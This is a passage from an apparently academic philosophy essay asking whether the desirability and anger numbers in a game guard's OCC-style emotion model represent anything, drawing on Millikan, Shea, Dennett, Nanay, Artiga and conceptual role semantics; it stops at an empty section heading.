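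A variable's assigned meaning can differ from what the variable tracks. If the author copies the variable from another character and forgets to change its name from "hunger", its assigned meaning is presumably something about food, but the guard challenges the right people because the number tracks the gate. Or the name may be right and the wiring wrong, so that the signal comes from a drawbridge on the other side of the castle. According to the manual, the number is then about the gate, but nothing the guard does well depends on the gate.

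If a variable's content comes from its function, its author can be wrong about what it represents. This kind of content is therefore a better answer to McDermott's complaint about wishful names than a manual entry would be.

### Which job the author assigned

OCC variables often have a function other than tracking goals. Reilly wanted Em to give artists control over their characters. An artist who thought the cat Lyotard would be funnier if it sulked after meals could make being fed undesirable. This wouldn't be a mistake about what is good for the cat, because the number's purpose would be to amuse the audience. The artist would have made a mistake if the audience was puzzled instead.

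If the guard's desirability variable is meant to convince the player, its content changes. The guard succeeds when the number falls at moments when a player would expect the guard to mind. Usually the guard's goal also suffers at those moments. But suppose somebody secretly copies the key, and the program lowers the goal's chance of success. A strongly negative rating is then correct if the number is meant to track the goal, but wrong if it is meant to convince the player, who can see no reason for the guard's rage.

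A variable can also do one job as a means to another. Many designers presumably compute ratings from goals because a character who cares about its goals is more believable. For natural functions, Shea counts only the outcome that contributes directly. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help keep it alive, but only getting the grape does so directly. A designer can intend a variable to do several jobs at once, and it isn't obvious which of them should fix the content. In the computed guard, the more immediate job is at least visible in the code, where a goal weight and two chances determine the rating. In the typed guard, the author enters an opinion of the scene as a number, and convincing a player may be the only job that number has.

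### The vending machine in Panama

The guard's content therefore depends on people's purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts this for artefacts and argues that the content of human thoughts is also derived.

Dennett's example is a drinks machine with a device for accepting US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q. A metal slug sometimes does too, which counts as a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters. If somebody ships the machine to Panama, it will accept Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters, with the same weight, size and metal. In Panama, balboas are the right coins and US quarters count as slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed. According to Dennett, if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas,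 it is correct the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states start to mean something when somebody puts it to use.

Emotion code is even easier to move. Suppose a second studio reuses the computed guard in a museum game and connects the input that used to report an open gate to the lid of a display case. The module stores −0.56 as before. If the studio chose the module to protect the case, the number is now about the lid, and a gate that triggered it would cause an error. If a programmer copied the module by accident along with some scenery, and the input happened to pick up the lid, the first −0.56 wouldn't be about anything. The evaluation can go wrong in the same way. A third studio might give the unaltered module to a ticket seller who is supposed to want the gate open. An opening gate would still produce −0.56, which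 is the wrong rating for her even though it was right for the guard.

Few philosophers would object to this treatment of a vending machine. Dennett then asks readers to imagine that they want to sleep until 2401 and build a giant robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. Nobody will be awake to supervise the robot, so it has to find energy, avoid dangers, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans, including some that its builder would have hated. Anyone who says that artefacts can have only derived content has to say it about this robot. Dennett argues that we are in the robot's position because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes, an idea he takes from Richard Dawkins, so if the robot's content is derived, ours is too. He also accepts that when two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about what the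 state means, in a person or a machine.

If this is right, having only derived content doesn't distinguish −0.56 from a sentry's belief that the gate is open.

In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa (2006) attribute four claims to Dennett: that humans lack original (underived) content, that they have only derived content, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original content doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. In a note they add that even if human development produces some innate representations, these aren't representations *for the genes*, because genes don't use them.

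This seems a fair reply to Dennett, but it has an odd consequence for the guard. Once the game is on sale, its author doesn't use −0.56 either, and players never see it. Only the guard's anger rule takes it as input. If a representation is for whatever uses it, then the number isn't for the author, even though the author gave it its function. (Whether a rule can be the right sort of user is a further question.)

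Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, takes Adams and Aizawa to concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content, and concludes that the distinction isn't important for cognition. If that is the only difference, the guard's number and the sentry's thought could both have the content that the open gate is a setback. But the number would have had a different content, or none, if a programmer had wanted something else.

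Nanay's first objection to comparing a programmer with natural selection, in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (2006), is that selection may not explain why we have the traits we have. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other passes the trait to her daughter. On a view Nanay takes from Elliott Sober, mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and the death of her mother's sibling is irrelevant. Karen Neander and others reply that selection does help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Dennett needs this reply to be right, but it is controversial.

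His second objection would stand even if they were. Somebody designed the corkscrew to open bottles, and that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. But natural selection acted on our ancestors' hearts, and it gives a present heart its function only if that heart is of the same type as theirs. We would still need to explain what makes them the same type.

- A shared function would make the explanation circular.
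- A shared shape won't do, because a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Shared descent puts an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. To keep them apart, we have to say that selection favoured them for different things, and that brings function back in.

Nanay concludes that design is enough to give a computer its function in a way that natural selection isn't enough to give us ours, so the computer's content is derived in a sense that ours isn't. He adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

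If Nanay is right about types, this answer to Dennett also puts most teleosemantic theories in trouble, since they too explain the function of a present state by what earlier states of its type did. Another answer avoids that problem. Derived content needs somebody to interpret a thing or assign it a meaning, and natural selection is not an agent that could do either. Dennett himself says that there is no representation at all in natural selection, so it has no purposes from which our thoughts could derive their content. Our thoughts may still owe their content to a history that we didn't choose, but that history didn't interpret them. The guard does have an author with purposes, and Dennett's argument doesn't remove this difference between the guard and us.

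### Swampman and the accidental guard

Theories that rely on history face a well-known objection. In a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy, called Swampman, walks, talks and seems to recognise the man's friends. But he has no evolutionary past and hasn't learned anything, so on a purely historical theory he has no thoughts, which many people find hard to believe. A theorist who drops the history can say that he has thoughts, but then has to explain what would make any of them mistaken.

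Shea uses two swamp monkeys to show how hard that is. One reaches for the grapes it sees and grasps them. The other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea argues that at the moment of their creation, nothing makes one monkey right and the other wrong. After a while, grasping grapes has helped to feed the first monkey and has reinforced its way of reaching, and from then on its reaching can fail. So Shea accepts that a swamp creature has no representational content at first, but on his theory it soon acquires some. If only evolutionary history counted, it would have none even after a long life of learning.

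Suppose a power surge corrupts a computer's memory and happens to write an exact copy of the guard's program there. The program runs, and an opening gate produces −0.56. The copy has no function from design, because nobody designed it. It doesn't learn, and it isn't an organism that its own behaviour could keep alive, so it would not acquire a function in either of those ways however long it ran. But it would acquire one as soon as a programmer found it and put it into a game.

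### Whether testing and tuning count as selection

Programmers usually refine a character by trying values, watching what happens and keeping what works. If this is a kind of selection, some of the guard's functions might not depend on design alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on selection in a related case in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in April 2023). They ask whether a large language model's internal states can be about the world, independently of how human readers interpret its output. Links to other words, sensory states or a store of knowledge wouldn't settle this, for the reason Harnad's dictionary illustrates. They argue that what matters is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. A state has this grounding when it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing and a history of selection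 has given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies, because text carries information about the world from writers who were in contact with it, and learning can serve as the selection.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

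The guard's record of an open gate meets the first condition because of the sensor. For the second, suppose the typed guard's author first set desirability to −0.2. Anger was then 0.35, below the threshold of 0.4, and testers complained that anybody could walk through the gate. The author tried −0.6, which raised anger to 0.55, and kept that value because the guard started challenging people.

No number reproduced here, so on a strict definition there was no selection. Justin Garson would relax the definition so that keeping some things and discarding others can be enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Nanay distinguishes selection that accumulates changes from selection that doesn't. When the fastest-growing clay crystal in a pool crowds out the rest without changing, the selection is of the second kind. The choice between −0.2 and −0.6 resembles that case. A guard module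 that a studio copies from game to game, improving it each time, is closer to the cumulative kind.

Even if tuning counts as selection, it gives the number a rather limited function. Any desirability below −0.3 pushes anger over the threshold, so testers who only check whether the guard challenges people can't have selected −0.6 over −0.4. At most, they selected a value below −0.3. They also kept the value because the scene played better, so the function it gained was to affect players.

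People's judgements don't by themselves stop tuning from giving a variable a function, even though a non-circular theory has to avoid relying on intentions. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. The clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, even though the feedback comes from a person. But the child's own learning adjusts the clapping, whereas the guard's author edits the number by hand. An automatic search that tried thousands of values and kept those that best protected the gate would be closer to the child's case, and it would select for something about the gate. The resulting value, however, would be learned rather than hand-coded.

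### The sensor error and the sign error

If the author wanted a guard who stops people opening the gate, and not just a scene that plays well, the sensor error is a straightforward misrepresentation, because a state that is supposed to occur when the gate is open has occurred when it is closed. The rating of −0.56 is then arguably false too. The guard's challenge does its job only when somebody has really opened the gate, so the rating ought to reflect what has really happened to the goal, not what the sensor reported.

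The sign error is more complicated. The author meant −0.6, so +0.6 is the wrong value for the job, but it tracks the gate as well as the right value would. By Shea's definition, a state carries information about a condition if the condition has a different probability given the state than it has overall:

$$P(\text{gate open} \mid \text{value stored}) \neq P(\text{gate open})$$

The guard stores +0.6 on exactly the occasions when it should have stored −0.6, so +0.6 carries the same information that −0.6 would have. The +0.6 is a false rating only if its job was to mark the event as bad on the scale the anger rule uses, where bad events get negative numbers. The author probably intended this. But one could also say that the value correctly signals an open gate and that the author failed to match the entry to the rule.

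The demand for robustness also matters when a system has never worked as designed. Shea allows a system to have a task function that it can no longer perform, so if the entry was once −0.6 and somebody corrupted it, the guard is failing at its task. If the entry was +0.6 from the beginning, the guard has never stopped anyone. Read literally, Shea's definition then gives it no task function of stopping people, so it can't be failing at one. On Nanay's principle that design is enough for a function, the guard still has that function, just as a corkscrew that left the factory bent would still be for opening bottles.

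In both errors, the guard violates a norm that comes from its author. That norm applies even if people stop reading the number. If the manual and all the variable names disappeared, −0.56 would still have the function the author gave it. But if the author had written exactly the same code for a guard meant to welcome intruders, the +0.6 would have been correct.

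## The view that the consuming process fixes the content

An author can give a number a function without settling exactly what the number represents. The −0.56 in the computed guard might be about the gate, the guard's goal, or what to do about Tom. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the answer depends on the processes that take the number as input. A state represents the condition that must hold for the processes that use it to perform their own functions in the normal way. Where those functions come from is a separate question, and we assume here that the guard's author has supplied them.

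### Producers and consumers

On Millikan's view, every representation has a producer, which generates it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. In one of her standard examples, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them if there is danger but otherwise wastes energy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the splash therefore represents danger at the place and time of the splash. This holds even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as splashes have coincided with danger often enough for diving to benefit beavers overall.

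Artiga states the rule more exactly in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. A state represents whatever condition has to appear in the least detailed explanation of how its consumers have performed their functions. The "least detailed" requirement excludes background conditions such as gravity. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, to describe the conditions under which a thing has historically performed its function, and these can be rare. A sperm cell needs an egg to perform its function, although very few ever reach one.

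Representations also come in sets, and differences within a set match differences in the world. For example, the location of a splash represents the location of the danger. On the natural scheme for the guard, a more negative number represents a bigger setback, so −0.28 represents half the setback that −0.56 does. But the guard's numbers have this graded content only if some consumer uses the differences in their size.

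### What the guard's consumers need

Suppose the guard also has a face, and a routine lowers its brows further as anger rises. Desirability then has one direct consumer, the rule that derives anger. The rule that picks an action and the routine that animates the face are indirect consumers, which depend on desirability through anger.

If the anger rule's job is only to average two magnitudes, it needs only two numbers and can do its job whatever is happening at the gate. What is happening there matters only if the rule's job is to produce anger on the right occasions, when somebody has set back the guard's goal by doing something forbidden. The rule then needs a negative desirability value to correspond to a real setback. But which occasions are right depends on what anger is for, and therefore on the rule that picks an action.

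That rule triggers a challenge, which works if someone has opened the gate and is still there to be stopped. On this view, then, the −0.56 is false in the sensor-error case, as it arguably was on the design view.

The typed guard's rule requires only an open gate and a person who opened it. The author could rename the variable "gate opened", and no consumer's success would depend on anything the new name left out. When the weight of the computed guard's goal drops to 0.1, however, that guard lets Tom pass. If the author wanted that, a challenge would now be a mistake even though the gate is open, because a challenge is worth making only when the open gate matters enough to the goal. So "desirability" suits the computed guard better than the typed one, partly because of how the guard uses the number.

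Any desirability below −0.3 leads to the same challenge, so −0.31, −0.56 and −0.9 could all mean "a serious setback" in the action rule. Only the face varies with finer differences, since the brows drop lower at −0.9 than at −0.31.

The guard's lowered brows have no effect at the gate unless somebody sees them. Artiga points out that a sender and a receiver can be parts of one organism or two separate organisms, as with the beavers. The guard's face is like the beavers' splash. The program, including the face routine, is the sender, and the player is the receiver. If the face were the only consumer, as it nearly is in EVE, the number would represent whatever has to be true for the *player's* response to succeed. For a player who reads scowls to decide when to approach, that might be "the guard is about to challenge me". For a player who wants a believable story, it might be "a guard would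 be angry at this point". In either case the content is for the audience, because the audience uses the signal and the guard does nothing differently or better because the number is right.

One could fairly object that in some games the scowl still works for the guard, because it keeps players away from the gate much as a growl keeps other dogs away from a bone. The number would then be about the gate, but only because a human player saw the face and decided not to open the gate.

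In the sign error, +0.6 carries as much information about the gate as −0.6 would have. But the anger rule treats positive and negative values differently, so the sign affects what the number represents. If the guard also has a routine that makes it smile when the value is positive, +0.6 falsely represents the event as welcome. If no routine uses positive values, +0.6 arguably represents nothing, and the guard lacks a representation it should have had.

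### Forbidden and blameworthy

Griffiths writes in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal* that one dimension of appraisal might be whether somebody in the situation has violated a norm. The guard's blameworthiness variable fits this description in a very thin sense. It feeds the anger rule, which leads to the challenge, and the challenge requires only that Tom's action match an entry in a list of forbidden actions. The size of the number matters a little, because it lets the guard ignore trivial breaches. When desirability is −0.56, for example, blameworthiness must exceed 0.24 to produce a challenge.

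Moral blame involves more than this. Suppose Tom opened the gate to pull a child out of the path of a runaway cart. Most people wouldn't blame him, but the guard stores 0.5 and challenges him. Judged by the processes that now use it, the 0.5 is correct, because Tom did open the gate without permission. The value would be false only if some process that uses it went wrong when Tom had an excuse.

The author could add such processes. One process might decide whether to trust Tom with the key tomorrow, which works well only if today's breach is evidence of how he will behave. Another might punish breaches to discourage more, and punishing Tom for an accident would serve no purpose. The guard might also ask Tom to explain himself and drop the matter if his reason is good enough. With these processes in place, a high value for Tom's rescue would lead the guard to distrust a reliable man, and we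 could say that the guard had misjudged him.

The guard would also need a way to find out about excuses. Millikan's reply to a well-known objection shows why. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, and it may die if it snaps while a crow is watching, so her theory seems to imply that the frog's visual state represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer has the function of signalling it, and the frog's eyes take in no information about infections. The guard's list of forbidden actions likewise contains no information about motives. Philosophers dispute whether Millikan's reply fits the rest of her theory, but if we accept it, adding new consumers wouldn't by itself change the content from "forbidden" to "blameworthy".

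### The frog and the fly

The frog is also the standard example of a more general difficulty. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asks us to assume that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and nothing else, fit that description. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful to its ancestors as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function of its fly detector either way. The choice affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet flicked past it has made a mistake if its state represents flies, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things.

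On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food, because the prey-catching system feeds the frog only when it catches food. Karen Neander argues that the state instead represents something small, dark and moving. She reasons that the frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two parts of the problem. *Horizontal* indeterminacy, which also arose with Dretske's bacteria, is about whether the state represents the insect or the pattern of light on the eye. Millikan's theory handles this well, because a pattern of light provides no food. *Vertical* indeterminacy is about which of the insect's properties the state represents. The insect's being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous all help explain why the consumer succeeded, so appealing to the consumer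 doesn't settle which one is represented.

A closed circuit in the sensor doesn't make the guard's challenge succeed either, so only the vertical part of the problem remains. When Tom opens the gate, a goal is threatened, success is less probable, and a response is called for, and it is still unclear which of these −0.56 represents.

Arithmetic helps a little. If the goal had a weight of 0.7 and the chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.1, we would get

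$$0.7 \times (0.1 - 0.9) = -0.56$$

The anger rule would respond just as it does to a goal of weight 0.8 whose chance has fallen by 0.7. So the rule can't use the number to determine how far the chance has fallen. Nor does the number seem to represent just that the chance has fallen by some amount, because the guard does nothing about an equal fall when the weight is only 0.1. The content "a goal is threatened, to this degree" fits the guard's behaviour better.

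Artiga's own solution is to choose the property that best explains why the others occur together. His example is a set of neurons that guide a dragonfly towards small moving targets. If the dragonfly hunted only mosquitoes, being a mosquito would explain why its targets were both small and nutritious, so the neurons would represent mosquitoes. In the guard's case, the open gate explains why success is less probable and why the goal is threatened, and neither of these explains why the gate is open. The awkward result is that the number would represent an open gate and have no evaluative content. If a stolen key and a broken hinge also lowered the number, no single event would explain all the cases, and a threat to the goal would again be the better candidate.

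Another objection to Millikan casts doubt on whether the consuming process fixes the content. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in that state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody planted a red flag among a group of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red.

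Millikan accepts the result but replies that a state needn't be caused by the property it represents. She points out that a tortoise can represent something as food even though nutritional value is invisible. The guard is like the kimu. The success of its challenge may depend on a threat to its goal, but it has no more idea of a threat than a kimu has of a snorf. The computed guard at least has a rule that responds to the weight of the goal. In the typed guard, no change in the goal can affect the −0.6, so if Neander's principle extends to such states, the −0.6 can't represent a threat to the goal.

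### Reports and orders

"A response is called for" is closer to an order than to a report. Shea calls the content of an order, such as "shut the gate", *directive*, and the content of a report, such as "the gate is open", *descriptive*. Millikan thinks that simple signals often have both kinds of content at once. She calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. For example, a hen's food call means both that there is food in a certain place and that the chicks should go there and eat. The descriptive content is the condition that the chicks' response depends on, and the directive content is the response that the call has the function of producing.

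Shea draws the distinction without dividing a system into producers and consumers. His definitions apply to an internal state *R* that carries information about a condition *C*, in a system with task functions:

- *R* has the directive content "produce *C*" if *R*'s producing *C* directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.
- *R* has the descriptive content "*C* obtains" if *C*'s obtaining when *R* occurs directly helps to explain this, and the explanation doesn't depend on *R*'s producing *C*.

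A state can meet both conditions. When someone is about to raise an arm, their leg and pelvic muscles tense before any feedback from the arm could arrive. This tensing depends on the command to the arm, which serves as a sign that the arm will soon be up. The command is therefore both an order to raise the arm and a report that the arm is going up.

The guard's desirability value of −0.56 meets the descriptive condition more easily. The number doesn't open the gate, but the challenge works because the gate is open. It is doubtful that the number also has directive content, with a challenge as what it directs. If the wind blows the gate open, desirability is still −0.56, but blameworthiness is zero, so the guard's rule gives an anger of only 0.28 and the guard doesn't issue a challenge. Shea reasons similarly about a brain area that registers the direction in which a surface is moving. If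 activity in this area directly drove a reaching movement, it would have directive content too. In people, the effect of the activity probably depends heavily on context, so he regards it as purely descriptive.

The anger value is a better candidate for directive content, because it always leads to a challenge when it is above 0.4. It also reliably follows a breach at the gate, so it could well be a pushmi-pullyu state, which both describes a situation and directs a response. Millikan reserves purely directive content for states that stop guiding behaviour once the system detects that it has reached its goal. The anger value does not qualify, because the guard never checks whether its challenge has worked.

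Artiga argues that the pushmi-pullyu idea attributes too much content. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer with a function, so there must be a condition that the consumer needs and an effect that the representation has the function of producing. The condition gives the representation descriptive content and the effect gives it directive content, so every representation must have both. But Millikan wanted to say that some human beliefs only describe and some desires only direct, which her theory would rule out.

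The obvious reply is that a belief has no particular effect, because people can act on it in countless ways. To test this, Artiga imagines beavers that variously hide, run away, attack, go to protect the burrow, or stop to think in response to a splash. Millikan can still say that the splash means danger, because danger made each of these responses useful. But to say so she has to specify which responses count, and the splash then has the function of producing one of them, which is enough to give it directive content.

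Shea answers that "do one of these five things" is unlikely to explain how a system succeeds, so on his definition it isn't directive content. He thinks Millikan could say something similar, and she probably can if she relies on the word "explanation" as heavily as he does. The dispute makes little difference to the guard's anger, which has a single effect on what the guard does. It would make more difference to desirability in a large program, where the same number might affect a character's mood, memory, conversation and plans. Artiga's argument would commit Millikan to saying that the number has the directive content "do something or other about all of these", while on Shea's account it could simply represent a setback.

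Researchers on human emotion have a similar disagreement. Sheredos, in *Motivating Emotional Content*, argues that philosophers commonly treat emotional content as purely descriptive, when it is also directive. He adds that psychologists' appraisal theories already imply that it is both. If he is right, finding an order in the guard's anger doesn't make it any less like an emotion.

### Pleasantness as a command

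In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue for a directive reading of valence, a state much closer to desirability. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. According to imperativism, which they defend, the pleasure of eating an apple is a command to get more of it. According to evaluativism, its main rival, the pleasure represents the apple as good. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends evaluativism, describes the two in *On Valence* as the only fully general philosophical theories of valence.

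Martínez and Barlassina use two rules of thumb for identifying commands, which they regard as reliable but not infallible. The first is that a state is more likely to be a command if it carries more information about what the creature will do than about the world it senses. Seeing a lush tree carries a lot of information about the tree but little about what the person looking at it will do, while the reverse is true of a motor instruction. The second is that a state is more likely to be a command if it comes late in the processing that leads from the senses to behaviour.

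Their main evidence is an experiment by Mower (1976), in which people rated how pleasant various temperatures felt. People who were too hot found cold pleasant and warmth unpleasant, and people who were too cold found the reverse. So one can infer almost nothing about the outside temperature or the person's body temperature from a high rating. Other research shows that such feelings strongly influence what people do to warm up or cool down.

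An evaluativist can answer that the feeling represents this outside temperature as good for a body in this state. Martínez and Barlassina object that "cold outside and hot body, or hot outside and cold body" is a disjointed property, and that cognition generally looks for unity. The objection is not very convincing, because "likely to bring the body back to its normal temperature" describes the same cases without "or", and is the sort of property an animal would benefit from representing.

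They also discuss models of choice. In a simple example, someone who is hungry but not thirsty gives an imagined apple a pleasantness of +5 and imagined water +1, and picks the apple. When the same person is thirsty but not hungry, the apple gets −1 and the water +10. These numbers determine the choice in the model, but they carry little information about the apple, because they also depend on hunger and thirst and, in more realistic models, on attitudes to risk and delay.

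Carruthers objects that neuroscientists locate valence in the orbitofrontal cortex, which they take to represent the value of outcomes. If valence were a command, he would expect to find it in the areas that control movement or maintain goals. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "get more of this" specifies what to get, not how to move, and that a command needn't be an intention. A marathon runner's pain may command her to stop while she fully intends to go on. They also think "value" in the neuroscientists' models is a measure of preference, which leaves open whether valence describes or commands.

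Nobody has reason to think that the guard's numbers feel like anything, but the two rules of thumb don't depend on feeling. If the only possible event is that somebody opens the gate and the only possible action is a challenge, −0.56 is equally informative about both, which makes it a pushmi-pullyu state. With more goals and events, the number becomes less informative about the world, because many different setbacks would produce it, but it doesn't become a better guide to behaviour, because a challenge also depends on blame. The guard computes it after combining the odds with the weight of its goal but before working out its anger. So the argument for valence doesn't carry over neatly to desirability. The argument fits anger better, since anger comes one step before the challenge and combines everything the guard takes into account.

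### Danger, loss and the open gate

The psychologist and appraisal theorist Richard Lazarus introduced the term *core relational theme* for the kind of significance a situation has for somebody's well-being, such as danger or loss. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adopted the term and, as Pineda (2012) explains, claims that emotions represent these themes rather than changes in the body. Prinz argues that natural selection favoured emotions because they promote useful behaviour, and that this behaviour would make no sense if emotions represented bodily changes. Fear, for example, often makes people run away from whatever frightens them, which makes sense if fear represents danger but not if it represents a pounding heart.

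This resembles Millikan's reasoning about the frog. Running away does its job when there is danger, just as shooting out the tongue does its job when there is food. On Prinz's theory, an emotion is still a perception of bodily changes, but this perception has the function of detecting danger, loss and so on. Somebody can therefore be afraid without applying the concept of danger.

The computed guard could meet the relational part of Prinz's claim, because its −0.56 depends on both what has happened to the gate and how much the guard's goal weighs. The guard also needs no concept of a setback to store the number. The typed guard meets less of the claim because its −0.6 doesn't vary with the relation between gate and goal, though its author presumably had that relation in mind.

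Neither guard has a body whose changes could carry the content, although a designer might simulate one. It is also hard to see how an open gate could be a danger or a loss *to the guard*. The guard is worse off only in the sense that something with a weight of 0.8 has become less likely. If the author set that weight to zero, there would be no setback, whereas a person who stopped caring about a bear would still be in danger from it.

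## The view that present role is enough, whatever the history

The copy of the guard that a power surge wrote into memory had no function, because nobody designed it. Yet it runs the same rules as the original, and if somebody connected it to a gate, it would challenge the same people. Use-based theories give both guards the same content. On these theories, a state means what it does because of its present part in perception, inference and action, and its origin doesn't matter. (Swampman can therefore have thoughts from his first moment.)

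### Conceptual role

The best-known theory of this kind is conceptual role semantics. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines a representation's meaning as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The theory takes an older idea, that a word's meaning is its use in communication, and applies it to what symbols do inside a brain or a computer.

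Block includes in a state's role what the state would do as well as what it actually does. The computed guard's desirability would shrink if its goal had less weight, and this is part of the variable's role even if the weight never changes. The typed −0.6 doesn't depend on the weight. Two guards that have always behaved identically can therefore have states with different roles.

The theory is most convincing for logical words. David Chalmers describes a standard example in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. A symbol means "and" if accepting P and Q separately leads a thinker to accept the sentence that joins them with the symbol, and accepting that sentence leads the thinker to accept each part. The symbol seems to need nothing else. A word like "gate" is harder to explain, because inferences lead from one thought to another and don't seem to connect thoughts to actual gates.

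The philosopher Gilbert Harman answers that a conceptual role lies partly outside the head, which is what "nonsolipsistic" means in the title of Harman (1987), *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he calls the word redundant, since there is no other way to conceive of a conceptual role.

### Symbols that a machine uses for itself

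Sloman (1985) argues in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that computers had symbols with a primitive meaning of their own long before anyone gave them cameras. His simplest case is a memory address, which directs the computer's activity to a particular location whether or not any person knows what the address stands for. On Sloman's rough definition, a symbol refers to an object, for a machine, if it makes the machine's activities involve that object. An instruction denotes an action, for the machine, if it makes the machine perform that action. Filing cabinets and photocopiers contain symbols but don't use them this way.

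For statements, Sloman proposes that a symbol means that P is the case if, in certain contexts, it causes the machine to do certain things only if P is the case. The guard's −0.56 nearly meets this condition for meaning that somebody has opened the gate, but the sensor error violates it, so on a strict reading the number never had that meaning. The definition allows for false statements only if "in certain contexts" excludes contexts with broken sensors.

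Sloman doesn't claim that such a machine understands as people do. He thinks "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, that different machines and animals have different subsets of them, and that it is pointless to ask which subset is the real thing. One ability he found missing from the computers of his day was having information matter to them, as it does to people. For that, a machine would need likes and dislikes of its own, and parts that create and change its goals, and neither guard has any such part. A machine that met these requirements would use symbols for its own purposes.

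He also distrusts lookup tables, and the typed guard is a very small one. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could prepare a table of answers that passed any particular set of tests, but we couldn't rely on it to answer a question the programmer hadn't anticipated.

A problem he raises about truth is also relevant to the sign error. A manual may state that 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", and that a certain operation is "and" because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same operation gives 0 whenever either input is 0, so it is "or" if we read 0 as "true" and 1 as "false". The formal operations fit both readings equally well.

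The guard's plus and minus signs are just as interchangeable. If the author reversed them throughout, so that setbacks got positive numbers and the anger rule required a positive desirability, the guard would behave exactly as before. So if anything makes −0.56 a bad rating, it is how the guard's rules use negative numbers, not the minus sign itself.

### A role written out in logic

Block's definition doesn't spell out the role of any particular state. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, do this for an OCC emotion, using a modified version of KARO, a logic for describing agents' beliefs, goals and actions. They have formalised all 22 OCC emotions, but the one they print in full is gratification, which combines approval of one's own praiseworthy action with pleasure at its desirable result. Without the subscripts that name the agent, their main proposition is

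$$G\kappa \wedge \mathrm{Acc}(\kappa, \kappa_{old}) \rightarrow [do(\alpha)]\Big(\big(G\kappa \wedge \mathrm{Acc}(\kappa, \kappa_{new}) \wedge \mathrm{Diff}(\kappa_{new}, \kappa_{old}, \kappa_{acc})\big) \rightarrow \mathrm{gratification}(\alpha, \kappa_{acc})\Big)$$

Here $G\kappa$ means that the agent has the goal κ, a set of conditions joined by "and". $\mathrm{Acc}(\kappa, \kappa_{old})$ means that $\kappa_{old}$ is the part of the goal that the agent believes it has achieved. Whatever follows $[do(\alpha)]$ holds after the agent performs the action α. $\mathrm{Diff}$ means that $\kappa_{acc}$ is the part of $\kappa_{new}$ that is not in $\kappa_{old}$, and that this part is not empty.

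Suppose a guard wants the gate shut and the lamp lit, and believes that neither is so. It shuts the gate. It now believes that the gate is shut, and it still has the whole goal, because the lamp is out. The newly achieved part is "gate shut", so we can infer that the guard is gratified at having shut the gate. (A companion proposition covers an action that completes the goal.)

The inference doesn't require the gate to be shut, because the formula depends on what the agent *believes* it has achieved. A broken sensor could therefore trigger gratification too. We can't infer that the guard experiences the emotion, or even that it believes the emotion has been triggered. Steunebrink and colleagues use a separate term for experiencing an emotion, because a triggered emotion may be too weak to pass its threshold.

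The role they specify includes less than the OCC description. It omits standards and counts an action as praiseworthy if it achieves part of a goal, so a guard that slammed the gate on a colleague's fingers would be just as gratified. They treat desirability as a number only when they discuss the intensity of hope and fear, and they leave open how to calculate it.

The logicians supply the logic's formal semantics, so that semantics doesn't by itself give the guard's states a meaning. They stipulate which basic sentences are true in which states and which goals each agent has. A formula containing the letter *p* is about the gate if *p* stands for "the gate is shut", but every theorem would still hold if *p* stood for "the vent is shut". The logic specifies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals must behave, but it doesn't show what makes a stored *p* in an actual machine a belief about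 a gate.

A use theorist can reply that a machine's state gets its content by playing the specified role, and that the logic only describes that role. William Rapaport thinks a computer can understand the symbols it uses through their internal relations alone. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, he allows that someone can still say what would make the symbols true, but only from a third-person perspective.

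### The greenhouse

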